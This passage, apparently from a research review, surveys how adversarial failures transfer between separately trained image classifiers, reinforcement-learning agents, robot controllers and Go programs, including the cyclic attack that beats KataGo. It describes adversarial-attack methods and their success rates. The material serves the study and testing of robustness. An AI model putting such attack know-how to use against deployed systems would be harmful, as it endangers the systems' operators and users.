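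Szegedy and colleagues also state that networks with different starting weights share failures, but they published no figures for networks that differ only in starting weights. The three networks had about 90,000 to 160,000 weights each, which is tiny by later standards.

Another of their experiments shows how an ordinary error rate can be mistaken for transfer. They perturbed training pictures to fool a network with two hidden layers, then gave them to a much simpler classifier, which got 21 percent wrong. The simple classifier also gets 21 percent of the unaltered pictures wrong, so the perturbations had no measurable effect on its error rate. Perturbations computed on the simple classifier made the larger network misclassify 48 percent of the pictures, although it made no errors on the unaltered versions. These perturbations were more than twice as large as the first set, but random noise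 twice their size caused an error rate of only 5 percent.

### Any error, or one particular error

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that image changes made to fool one network often caused errors in others, but rarely the same error. They used five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. When they changed the photographs to cause any error in one network, between 61 and 95 percent also fooled another. When they aimed for one particular wrong label, chosen by hand to be far from the truth, the network they were attacking gave that label every time, but no other network gave it for more than 4 percent of the photographs.

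The gap makes sense because a photograph has 999 possible wrong labels, and only one of them is the chosen one. A transfer rate therefore depends on whether it counts any wrong label or only the chosen one. If a perturbation makes one network call a dog a sea lion, another network will probably also mislabel the dog, but its answer could be almost anything.

The perturbations were large, averaging about 9 percent of the brightness range. Liu and colleagues could also fool each network with changes less than a tenth that size, but those did not transfer well. Perturbations did not clearly transfer better between networks with similar architectures. Those from VGG-16, which has a different design, fooled ResNet-50 on 83 of the 100 photographs, while those from two larger versions of ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, fooled it on 79 and 82, differences that could easily be chance.

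The networks' gradients for the same photograph were almost perpendicular, so by the linear formula of Demontis and colleagues, a step along one network's gradient should have done almost no damage to another. The prediction probably failed because the formula describes small steps, whereas this search took 100 steps and ended far from the original photograph. For one photograph, Liu and colleagues also mapped the region in which each network still gave the right answer, and the edges of these regions lined up well.

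To make the chosen label transfer, they searched for perturbations that fooled four of the networks and tried them on the fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen label for 11 to 46 percent of photographs, depending on which network they held out. These perturbations were about a third larger than before, but larger perturbations computed on a single network had not helped, so the gain probably came from using several networks. When any wrong label counted, at least 94 percent of the perturbations computed on four networks fooled the fifth, and they were smaller than those computed on one. An input that fools several different models is therefore much more likely to fool another than an input found using only one.

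Liu and colleagues tested the perturbed photographs on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its model or training data. Each perturbation was meant to produce a chosen label. When the perturbations were computed on VGG-16 alone, Clarifai gave 57 percent of the photographs labels unrelated to the picture, and 2 percent a label close to the chosen one. When they were computed on four networks, the figures were 76 and 18 percent. Clarifai had its own set of labels, so the researchers judged by eye which labels were unrelated or close.

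Later methods did better from a single source model. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) describes a separate network trained to produce the perturbations. 47 percent of that network's perturbations made ResNet-50 give the chosen label when VGG-19 was the source model. The 4 percent ceiling of 2016 was therefore largely a limit of the search method, and a low transfer rate in any test may mean only that the attack was weak.

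### Convolutional networks and transformers

All five of those networks were *convolutional*, meaning they scan a picture with small filters. A *vision transformer* instead cuts the picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested transfer between the two families. For every ordered pair of networks, they took 1,000 pictures that both classified correctly, perturbed them with three attacks, and recorded the highest of the three transfer rates. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results. BiT (Big Transfer) is a convolutional network that, like the transformers, first learned from a much larger picture collection.

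| Perturbation computed on | Tried on transformer (ViT-L-16) | Tried on BiT-50 | Tried on ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (ViT-L-16) | 90% | 43% | 13% |
| BiT-50 | 6% | 100% | 7% |
| ResNet-56 | 5% | 23% | 86% |

When the row and column name the same network, the perturbation came from a separately trained copy of it. Transfer between copies was strong, at 71 to 100 percent on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. The results for the two conventional ResNets, 71 to 86 percent, are the most reliable evidence of the effect of retraining, because the copies of the transformers and of BiT may have started from the same pretrained weights and so been only partly independent.

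These rates are far above the 13 percent that Kurakin and colleagues measured between two copies of one design. The two studies used different pictures and networks, and Mahmood and colleagues reported the best of three attacks for each pair. One of those attacks carries part of each step's direction into the next, which tends to make perturbations transfer better.

Transfer between dissimilar networks was weak and often stronger in one direction than the other. Perturbations computed on the transformer fooled BiT-50 seven times as often as those computed on BiT-50 fooled the transformer. Failures also rarely carried over from BiT-50 to ResNet-56, even though both are convolutional networks.

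Mahmood and colleagues tested a defense that chooses at random, for each picture, between a transformer and a BiT network. Their attack, which followed the gradients of both networks together, succeeded 74 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, 84 percent on CIFAR-100 and 92 percent on ImageNet. A picture that fools only one of the networks succeeds half the time, so at least 48, 69 and 84 percent of the pictures, respectively, must have fooled both. The two networks shared many failures, but searches that used only one network seldom found them. A low rate of exact transfer is therefore poor evidence that no single input will fool both models.

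The random choice did help against an attacker who could not see inside either network. One such attack repeatedly queries the system and adjusts the picture according to the answers. Under this attack, the pair's accuracy was 32 to 73 percentage points higher than a single network's, depending on the dataset.

### The same test for many attacks

By the mid-2020s, researchers had published more than a hundred attacks designed to transfer, often tested under different conditions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reran them under one protocol, using 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures and changing no pixel by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They computed the perturbations on ResNet-50 unless an attack needed something else. Some published methods did no better than established ones under this protocol.

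The table shows how often four of the attacks fooled ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks, and four transformers.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Other convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 49% | 33–55% | 12–19% |
| Ten small steps | 100% | 18–37% | 8–16% |
| Ten small steps with momentum | 100% | 37–58% | 15–28% |
| GRA, a later method | 98% | 82–85% | 46–73% |

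Taking ten small steps fits the perturbation closely to the source network, ResNet-50, so it works better there than one large step but worse on every other network in the table. Momentum carries earlier steps forward, which smooths out some of the source's peculiarities. GRA succeeds almost as often on ResNet-50 as the plain ten-step attack, and it succeeds 46 percent of the time on the standard transformer (ViT), compared with 8 percent for the plain attack. Both attacks were tested with the same pictures, networks and permitted change.

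The low rates from convolutional networks to transformers in 2021 were thus partly due to the attacks available. Mahmood and colleagues allowed almost exactly the same change per pixel on ImageNet, and their ResNet-50 perturbations fooled transformers 19 to 25 percent of the time. Architecture still matters in 2026, since each of the four attacks worked less well on every transformer than on any of the convolutional networks. But the transfer rate from ResNet-50 to a transformer also depends on the attack.

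The benchmark's success rate counts every wrong answer, including any that the target would have given on the unaltered picture. This hardly matters for accurate networks. It probably explains an odd result for an adversarially trained network, which misclassified 40 percent of the pictures under each of the three simpler attacks and 50 percent under GRA. If it already gets many unaltered pictures wrong, most of the 40 percent isn't transfer. (As Wang and colleagues define the measure, a reader cannot separate the two.)

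### Retraining a game-playing agent

An agent's mistake changes what it sees next, so errors can build up over a game, whereas a classifier's mistake affects only one picture. Researchers therefore usually measure how much the input changes lower the agent's score. Huang and colleagues did this for the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C. DQN estimates the future reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate, while TRPO and A3C directly adjust how likely the agent is to take each action.

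For each game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five agents from different starting weights. They kept up to three that reached at least 80 percent of the best agent's score. They then perturbed every frame an agent saw, computing the change using that agent, another agent trained with the same algorithm, or an agent trained with a different algorithm.

The damage decreased in that order, but perturbations, especially larger ones, remained harmful even across algorithms. In many cases, perturbations computed on the agent itself cut the score by at least half while changing each pixel by at most a thousandth of the brightness range, which is too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image to record.

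Perturbations that changed a few pixels by a lot were the exception to this order. For most combinations of game and algorithm, they worked nearly as well on agents trained with a different algorithm as on the source agent. In Pong, one such perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one, which might fool any agent that has learned to follow the ball, whatever its weights. This is more like an optical illusion than the faint patterns people usually mean by adversarial perturbations.

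There is little evidence on transfer between seeds. Some combinations of game and algorithm, such as Seaquest with A3C, produced only one agent good enough to keep, leaving no second seed to test. All the agents had the same architecture, with fewer than a million weights, so the experiment did not test what happens when the algorithm and the network both change, or whether larger agents behave the same way. Because the weaker agents were dropped, the results cover only transfer between successful training runs.

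Attackers can also use transfer against an agent that is still learning. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) tried to disrupt an agent's training with perturbations computed on a replica of its network, relying on them to carry over to the original.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Robots can also learn by copying recorded human demonstrations instead of collecting rewards. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, tested five imitation algorithms on three simulated robot-arm tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can to a bin, and fitting a square nut over a rod. For each trained controller, they computed one fixed perturbation per task and added it to every camera image. No pixel changed by more than about 6 percent of the brightness range.

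This study gives exact figures for the steps that Huang and colleagues compared. The table shows how often four of the controllers completed the can task, so lower figures mean a more effective attack. The fifth controller, trained by implicit behaviour cloning, completed the task only 2 percent of the time even without an attack, so it can serve as a source of attacks but not as a useful target.

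| Perturbation | Plain imitation | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion policy | VQ-BET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Random noise | 72% | 83% | 99% | 93% |
| From a different algorithm | 1–47% | 11–57% | 31–88% | 50–91% |
| From a separately trained copy | 2% | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| From the controller itself | 0% | 5% | 0% | 1% |

Plain imitation maps each image directly to an action. LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier images, a diffusion policy starts from random actions and refines them step by step, and VQ-BET uses a transformer. Despite these differences, every perturbation made for another algorithm did more harm than random noise. Sometimes the gap was only a couple of points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 90 attempts per combination.

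The damage depended as much on which controller the perturbations were computed on as on which controller received them. Perturbations computed on the diffusion policy did the most damage to each of the other three controllers. In the nut task, they cut the success rate of plain imitation to 4 percent, compared with 64 percent under random noise. Perturbations computed on plain imitation left the diffusion policy succeeding 93 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent under noise. A tester who could compute perturbations only on the plain imitation controller would have wrongly concluded that the diffusion policy was safe.

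Perturbations hardly transferred in the cube task. A perturbation computed directly on the diffusion policy reduced its success from 100 to 47 percent, but one computed on a separately trained copy reduced it only to 97 percent. Kalra and colleagues suggest that lifting a cube leaves more room for error than the other tasks. The robot could then still succeed after a small disturbance to its movements, even if both networks responded to the perturbation in the same way. A task's transfer rate therefore depends on both how similar the networks are and how much error the task tolerates.

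In the cube task, the reported 88 percent loss from transfer is the relative drop in the LSTM-GMM controller's success rate, which fell from 95 to 11 percent. Random noise alone lowered it to 41 percent, so transfer may not account for the whole loss.

All the controllers process images with the same type of network (ResNet-18) and learned from human demonstrations of the same tasks. These similarities may account for part of the transfer, and the experiment doesn't show how much would remain with a different image network.

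### Robots pushed slightly off course

In the tests on Atari games and robot arms, the attacker must change the image after the game or camera produces it and before the network receives it. Anyone with that much control over an agent's input could do a lot of harm without a carefully designed perturbation. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) instead changed the physical state of a simulated robot, shifting its position, joint angles or speed by a tiny amount, as a bump in the ground might.

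They worked from the outside, without using a controller's weights. A search program tried small displacements, estimated from the results which others were likely to make the robot fall, and tried those next. Xiong and colleagues then placed controllers trained with other algorithms in the same states. These are the results for Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to keep moving forward without falling over, with controllers trained by A2C (a close relative of A3C), PPO and TRPO:

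| Failure states found on | Tried on | Share that also made the target fail |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A2C | 98% |
| TRPO | A2C | 97% |
| TRPO | PPO | 23% |
| A2C | PPO | 13% |

The A2C controller failed in nearly every state where another controller had failed, while the PPO controller survived most such states. Averaging the transfer rates from PPO to A2C and from A2C to PPO would hide this difference. Nearly all the failures a tester found on PPO would also occur on A2C, but most of those found on A2C would not occur on PPO.

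The PPO controller's 13 percent failure rate on A2C's failure states is still high, about 32 times its 0.4 percent rate under random displacements. A2C failed 1.3 percent of the time under random displacements and about 76 times as often on PPO's failure states. The gap between the two controllers is much smaller in these ratios than in the raw failure rates, though both ratios depend on small and uncertain base rates.

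Most of the PPO failure states that Xiong and colleagues' search found on Hopper were recoverable. They trained a backup controller to take over when a fall seemed likely, and it prevented about 98 percent of those failures. They acknowledge that no controller could keep the robot upright in some states, but A2C's failures in the recoverable ones reflect a weakness of A2C.

The kind of weakness is less clear. Each controller has its own way of hopping, so a state taken from PPO's movements may be unfamiliar to A2C even without a displacement. The random displacements do not rule this out, because they started from the tested controller's own movements. Distinguishing a shared failure from mere unfamiliarity would also require starting A2C from PPO's undisturbed states and counting how often it fell.

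Results for other robots varied. Every other controller for Ant, a four-legged robot, failed more than 78 percent of the time in the failure states found for the Ant controller trained with the algorithm DDPG. Failures on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, were less likely to transfer. The study used one ready-made controller for each combination of robot and algorithm, so a second A2C run might have behaved quite differently. Until someone repeats the test with more seeds, the asymmetry on Hopper can be attributed only to the particular controllers tested.

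### Perturbations carried from one game to another

The largest change in these experiments is to the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) computed a perturbation from a single frame of one Atari game, with an agent trained on that game, and added it to every frame seen by an agent playing a different game. Korkmaz measured the damage as the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop, so 100 percent means the agent did as badly as if it had chosen the worst action every time.

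Korkmaz used two methods to compute the perturbations. One looks for the smallest change that alters the agent's action, and the other also favours changes concentrated in fewer pixels.

| Game played by the target | Random noise | From another game, smallest change | From another game, concentrated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 8% | 2% | 50% |
| RoadRunner | 3% | 92% | 82% |
| JamesBond | 4% | 30% | 91% |
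| CrazyClimber | 5% | 4% | 99% |
| TimePilot | 3% | 2% | 31% |
| Pong | 5% | 97% | 95% |

The concentrated perturbations did far more harm than noise in all six games, while the other perturbations did so in only three. In CrazyClimber, the damage ranged from almost none to almost total failure, depending on the method. Each figure is an average over ten playthroughs, but most of these gaps are too wide to be due to chance.

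Korkmaz concludes that agents trained on different games learn some of the same fragile features. Visual similarity between the games does not seem to explain this, since it did not correlate with how much damage carried over, according to a summary of the work published by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

Part of the harm may arise simply because a fixed perturbation biases the agent towards one action for the whole game. In JamesBond, the agent lost 61 percent of the possible score under a fixed perturbation from the same game, but only 10 percent when a new perturbation was computed for every frame. The fixed perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which prevented it from jumping far enough over obstacles. In CrazyClimber, repeating one action also left the agent stuck. A fixed perturbation could harm two agents in this way even if they had little in common,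 because it could bias each towards a different action.

Adversarial training did not remove the problem. Korkmaz took perturbations computed on ordinary agents and applied them to agents trained to resist such attacks:

| Game played by the resistant agent | Random noise | From an ordinary agent, same game | From an ordinary agent, another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 2% | 40% | 55% |
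| Pong | 2% | 100% | 66% |
| BankHeist | 6% | 76% | 24% |

In RoadRunner, the perturbation from another game did more damage than the one from RoadRunner itself, so a source more similar to the target does not always produce the more harmful perturbation.

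## Hard situations found for one agent and replayed on others

An agent can also fail when nobody has tampered with its observations. A badly placed wall or an awkward starting posture can occur in ordinary use, whereas perturbing Atari frames requires an attacker who controls the screen. When two agents fail in the same situation, they may share a flaw, or the situation may be hard for any agent.

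### Simple mazes that defeat good navigators

Ruderman and colleagues used a search to find three-dimensional mazes that defeat their otherwise capable navigation agents. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) call the search method derivative-free optimisation in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*. The search tests mazes and uses only the resulting rewards, not the agent's weights, to decide which mazes to try next, aiming for the lowest average reward.

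Random sampling almost never produced a maze in which the agent was likely to fail, but the search found some in which it failed nearly every time, so lucky successes are not a serious worry. The researchers then removed walls from these mazes. The agent kept failing even after many walls were gone and the mazes were simpler than the ones the search had started from.

The study is evidence that agents can share such failures, but its abstract gives no figures for how often these failures carried over to other agents and architectures.

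Retraining does not always preserve an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar mazes. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested whether agents in a simpler maze game pursue a goal's colour or its shape when they must choose between the two, and found that the behaviour could change with the random seed. It concludes that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may no longer hold after retraining with a different seed.

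### Hard for every agent, or a flaw they share

Some mazes defeat nearly every agent simply because they are hard. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), agents trained on 15-by-15 grids had to solve mazes of 101 by 101 cells while seeing only their immediate surroundings. Agents trained with the best method reached the goal 8 percent of the time, and those trained with two other methods 4 percent. A tester who replayed one agent's failures on another would have measured a transfer rate above 90 percent, but these mazes would challenge people too, since solving them requires remembering which corners one has explored.

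To tell whether two agents fail because a situation is hard or because they share a flaw, a tester first has to show that the situation is solvable. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022) does this by giving its agents 648 steps, enough for an optimal agent to finish any possible 16-by-16 maze. But a solvable maze may still be very hard, because an agent without a map could need hundreds of steps to find a goal that a solver with a map can walk straight to. The tester therefore also has to show that a person or a reference program can solve the maze easily with the same information as the agents. If so, the maze's difficulty does not explain why both agents fail.

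Running the same search against different solvers also helps. In *Learning to Design Games* (2017), a program learned to build mazes against an optimal solver, two simple search rules and an agent trained with DQN. The mazes developed differently for each solver, though they should have become similar if only general difficulty mattered. A maze built against the optimal solver is as hard as the program can make it for anyone, while one built against a weaker solver can exploit that solver's habits.

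The agents' failures in the mazes of Ruderman and colleagues look like a shared flaw by this standard. Removing walls should generally make a maze easier for a competent navigator, yet the agents still failed.

### Taking over from a stranger

Finding solvable situations is harder for robots, because a robot that has begun to topple may be impossible to save. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) solved this by taking situations from successful runs. One agent, the "stranger", completes a run with a simulated robot, and a separately trained agent then takes over from a point partway through that run. Since the stranger finished well from that point, the robot's position there must have been recoverable.

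They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four robots and four algorithms. They ran each agent 200 times, kept the best 100 runs, and took five moments from each. The other agents for the same robot then started from those moments. An agent failed if the simulator ended the run early, usually because the robot had fallen over.

The table shows how often agents failed after taking over from another agent trained with the same algorithm. The last column shows how often the agents they replaced failed when restarted from the same moments. SAC and TD3, like PPO, are reinforcement-learning algorithms.

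| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Strangers' own failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (two legs, full body) | 38% | 61% | 82% | 0.6–3.9% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 27% | 37% | 70% | 0–0.8% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 33% | 20% | 57% | 0.4–0.9% |
| Ant (four legs) | 3% | 10% | 4% | 0.6–1.1% |

So an agent often fails from positions that are safe for another, even when the two differ only in their random seed. Results vary widely around the averages. For SAC on Humanoid, the spread was 34 percentage points either side of the 38 percent, so handovers must have usually worked for some pairs of agents and rarely for others.

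Lan and colleagues watched the robots to see what went wrong. Each agent kept its balance by holding the upper body in a fixed posture, but different agents had settled on different postures. An agent that takes over has to move the robot into its own posture without losing balance, which it never had to do in training. The positions that different agents visited had almost no overlap, even when the agents were trained with the same algorithm. The four-legged Ant is much harder to tip over.

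Handovers between agents trained with the same algorithm were not reliably safer. On Walker2d, SAC agents failed less often after taking over from PPO agents (15 percent) than from other SAC agents (27 percent). PPO agents failed 87 percent of the time after taking over from SAC agents.

The contrast was largest for Humanoid agents trained with SA-PPO, a version of PPO designed to withstand perturbed observations. These agents failed in only 0.1 percent of restarts from their own positions, but agents trained with the three other algorithms failed in 84 to 96 percent of restarts from those positions. The SA-PPO agents also failed 77 percent of the time after taking over from one another, so their resistance to small changes in observations did not prepare them for an unfamiliar posture.

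These results give more reason to suspect that Xiong and colleagues' A2C controller failed in a PPO controller's Hopper states partly because those states were unfamiliar to it. Lan and colleagues did not test A2C, but their PPO agents failed in 57 percent of other PPO agents' Hopper states, even though no one had disturbed those states or selected them for causing failures.

Relay failures also limit what a tester can learn from a list of the source agent's failures. The list omits every position that the source agent handles well, and the target fails from many of those positions.

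The strangers almost always succeeded from the same positions, so general difficulty cannot explain these results. When Lan and colleagues sometimes restarted a SAC agent during training from positions it had visited earlier, its relay failure rate fell to less than a third in most settings, without harming its ordinary performance.

A tester with access to an agent's internals might be able to predict some of these failures. SAC agents learn to estimate the reward they can still expect. On Humanoid, an agent's estimate averaged about 590 in its own positions, but only about 103 in other SAC agents' positions where it went on to fail.

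### Weaker agents as a guide to rare failures

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used failures from earlier in an agent's training to find the failures that remained at the end. Their humanoid had to stand without falling, and the typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A tester who ran 300,000 random attempts, more than the agent's whole training took, would still have a 6 or 7 percent chance of seeing no falls.

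A second network predicts how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting condition. It learns from attempts recorded during training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. To test the finished agent, Uesato and colleagues drew a batch of starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. They compared this method with random testing and with replaying the exact starting conditions that had caused failures in training. The table gives the median number of attempts needed to find one failure, over five agents per task.

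| How the tester chose starting conditions | Simulated driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replay of earlier failures | No failures found | 10,000 |
| Learned predictor | 5 | 33 |

The predictor needed 198 times fewer attempts than random testing in the median driving case and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Replaying old failures did much worse. In driving, fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks could occur under test conditions, and none made the finished agent crash. One of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle every starting condition that had made its earlier versions fall, but it still fell from others. A tester who only replayed old failures would have judged both the driving agent and this humanoid agent safe. The general pattern of dangerous starting conditions carried over better than the individual cases.

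To explain why the method can work, Uesato and colleagues consider a simple case in which the probability of failure is a product:

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

Here g(x) depends only on the starting condition x and h(θ) only on the agent θ. Suppose g is 0.5 for one track and 0.05 for another. A weak agent with h = 1 crashes 50 percent of the time on the first track and 5 percent on the second, while a strong agent with h = 0.001 crashes 0.05 percent and 0.005 percent of the time. The strong agent crashes so rarely that a tester could hardly learn from it which track is worse, but the tester can find out quickly from the weak agent. The predictor's estimate of the strong agent's overall failure rate can be far off even when it correctly identifies the worse track.

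Real agents do not follow this formula exactly. The formula also does not separate difficulty from shared flaws. A starting condition can have a high g either because it is hard for any agent or because all these agents learned the same bad habit.

Finding one failure fast does not prove that the weaker agents fail in all the same ways as the final one, but a further experiment by Uesato and colleagues gives better evidence. They used the predictor to estimate the final agent's overall failure rate, testing risky conditions more often and giving each of those results less weight to compensate. They needed 15,000 humanoid attempts instead of 510,000 to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 percent confidence. If the predictor had overlooked a common type of failure, the estimates would have varied too much for this to work.

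But the weaker agents were earlier versions of the agent under test, so they were not independently trained. The relay results suggest that two humanoids trained from different seeds may stand in different ways, so a predictor built from one might work poorly on the other.

### Test cases that defeat many agents

In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Betten, Mazouni and colleagues measured the transfer of failures between separately trained agents. They trained more than 100 PPO agents on each of four simplified Atari games: Asterix, Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each test case started from a moment in a game, with all later random events fixed in advance, and an agent failed if its game ended within ten steps.

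An existing search program, MDPFuzz, generated at least 20,000 situations in which the best agent in each game failed. Betten and colleagues checked which of these another strong agent could survive, then tested a selection of the survivable ones on 20 agents that had not been used in the search.

| Game | Average failure rate of the 20 other agents | Share of generated cases confirmed solvable |
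|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42% | 74% |
| Breakout | 24% | 63% |
| Seaquest | 50% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | 88% | 38% |

Even with the same algorithm, similar scores and the same search program, the transfer rate ranged from 24 to 88 percent depending on the game, so a rate measured in one game is a poor predictor of the rate in another. The game with the highest rate also had the fewest cases confirmed to be survivable. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the unconfirmed cases are impossible. If so, every agent would fail them, and a tester would learn nothing about any agent from them.

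The paper's own method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, is meant to find test cases that will remain useful for future agents. It runs each candidate case on a panel of agents and scores it by the share that fail, except that a case every agent fails scores zero. With 15 agents, the highest possible score is therefore 14/15. To avoid collecting many copies of the same situation, the method also groups cases by how varied and how confident the agents' responses are, and keeps only the hardest case in each group.

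Using a panel of 15 agents to select from the same MDPFuzz failures raised the failure rate of the 20 other agents by about 5 percentage points in Asterix, 17 in Breakout, 10 in Seaquest and 6 in Space Invaders. Larger panels produced harder tests, but each added agent helped less than the one before, while the computation needed to run the panel grew in proportion to its size. As with the image perturbations that Liu and colleagues computed on several networks, a situation that makes several models fail is more likely to make another model fail.

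One surviving agent is weak evidence that a case is fair. These games offer only a few moves, and the random events are fixed, so an agent may survive because its usual move happens to be the right one. A case that 14 of 15 strong agents fail could still be very hard, even though one survives.

A result from Asterix suggests the opposite. Betten and colleagues also collected the 2,500 highest-scoring cases without sorting them by type. The 20 other agents failed in 95 percent of these cases on average, and a single agent accounted for 91 percent of the successes. That agent must have survived about nine cases in ten, while the other 19 survived almost none. Agents trained this way can therefore learn to handle most of these cases, so the other 19 probably share a weakness. However, many of the 2,500 cases may be variations on a few situations, in which case the result would show one shared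 weakness rather than thousands.

### Averaging five agents

If separately trained agents fail in different situations, a group of them should be safer than any one alone, because the others can outvote the one about to make a mistake. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent averaged the estimates of nine DQN networks and took the move with the highest average. In one position, a single network's estimates strongly favoured stepping into the lava, but the average did not. The group had significantly fewer catastrophes than a single agent, though it still had some.

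However, OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, reports that averaging five PPO agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps through levels it has never seen. The researchers suspect that the average may follow one agent's plan at one step and another's at the next, so the group can miss a jump that each member would have made alone. A jump into lava takes about five steps, and the agent cannot change course in mid-air. In the grid worlds every move takes effect at once, so switching between plans matters less. Another possible reason is that all five agents tended to fail at the same places.

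This explanation is plausible but untested, and another result fits it only loosely. The more the five agents disagreed about how much reward to expect, the more likely a catastrophe was in the next step, at least for agents trained on only ten levels. This means the agents' expectations differed before at least some catastrophes, but agents with different expectations can still all jump into the same lava.

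A direct test would have each agent play the same levels alone and count how many agents fail on each one. Suppose every agent fails on 10 percent of levels. Three or more of the five would then fail together on about 0.9 percent of levels if their failures were independent, and on 10 percent if they always failed on the same levels. A result near 0.9 percent would support the researchers' explanation, because the group would then be failing on levels where most of its members succeed alone. If the result were near 10 percent, the agents would be sharing their failures, and no way of combining their votes could help much.

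## Opponents trained to beat one Go program, played against others

An opponent can also be a failure case, and unlike a maze it reacts to what the agent does. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by competing with copies of themselves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that an adversary in such a game can often win just by causing small changes in the other robot's movements. But those robots performed below human level, so they may have lost only because they were poorly trained. Wang and colleagues therefore turned to Go, a board game in which programs have surpassed the best human players. Their paper and its sequel, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), are probably the most fully documented case of one flaw in many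 separately trained agents.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Touching stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one.

### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then looks ahead by trying possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it looks ahead on each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo plays better than any human with more than 128 visits per move.

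The adversary started with random weights and trained by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Most programs of this kind look ahead by assuming that the opponent would choose the same moves they would. The adversary instead used grey-box access to KataGo's network to get the opponent's replies. Since a beginner would lose every game against the finished KataGo, the adversary first played early versions. It moved on to later versions as it began to win, and finally to versions that looked further ahead.

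The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. After the researchers added a rule to KataGo that prevents early passing, this adversary lost every game. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it learned what they call the cyclic attack.

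In this attack, the adversary places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring with a move that even a player with a few months' experience might find. Yet it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

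This adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 72 percent of 50 games against KataGo with ten million visits. Training it took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The same adversary lost to one of the researchers, a Go novice. On a public server, where it played more than 2,300 games, its rank settled at about the level of a beginner. A player that beat KataGo through skill would beat beginners even more easily, so the adversary must be exploiting a weakness that KataGo has and beginners lack. (Against people, the adversary still predicted the moves KataGo would make, which may have weakened its play. Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have won many more games with better predictions.)

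The adversary's poor play also makes it useful for measuring transfer. A beginner should almost never beat a strong program, so even a few wins against another strong program are evidence of a shared weakness. Wins by a brilliant player would be weaker evidence, because such a player might beat several programs that have no flaw in common. The weakness also can't be explained by the positions being hard in general, since beginners can handle the positions in which the program fails.

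### From 2.5 to 78 percent

Wang and colleagues tried the adversary on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs that learned by self-play. Tseng and colleagues later trained a program from scratch, only on its own games, with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. They estimate that it plays about as well as the best humans when it uses 32,768 visits.

| Opponent | How the attack carried over | Opponent's visits | Attacker's win rate |
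|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo (source) | – | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Leela Zero | Unchanged | Up to 40,000 | 6.1% (8 of 132) |
| ELF OpenGo | Unchanged | 80,000 | 3.5% (5 of 142) |
| Transformer program | Unchanged | 512 | 2.5% |
| Transformer program | Refitted by further training | 65,536 | 78% |
| KataGo bot on a public server | Learned by a human expert | Not stated | 93% (14 of 15) |

The difference between Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo could easily be due to chance, because their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, at about 3 to 12 percent and about 1 to 8 percent. The difference between the two results for the transformer program is far too large to be due to chance. That program also had much less look-ahead against the unchanged adversary, which should have made it easier to beat, so the true difference is probably even larger.

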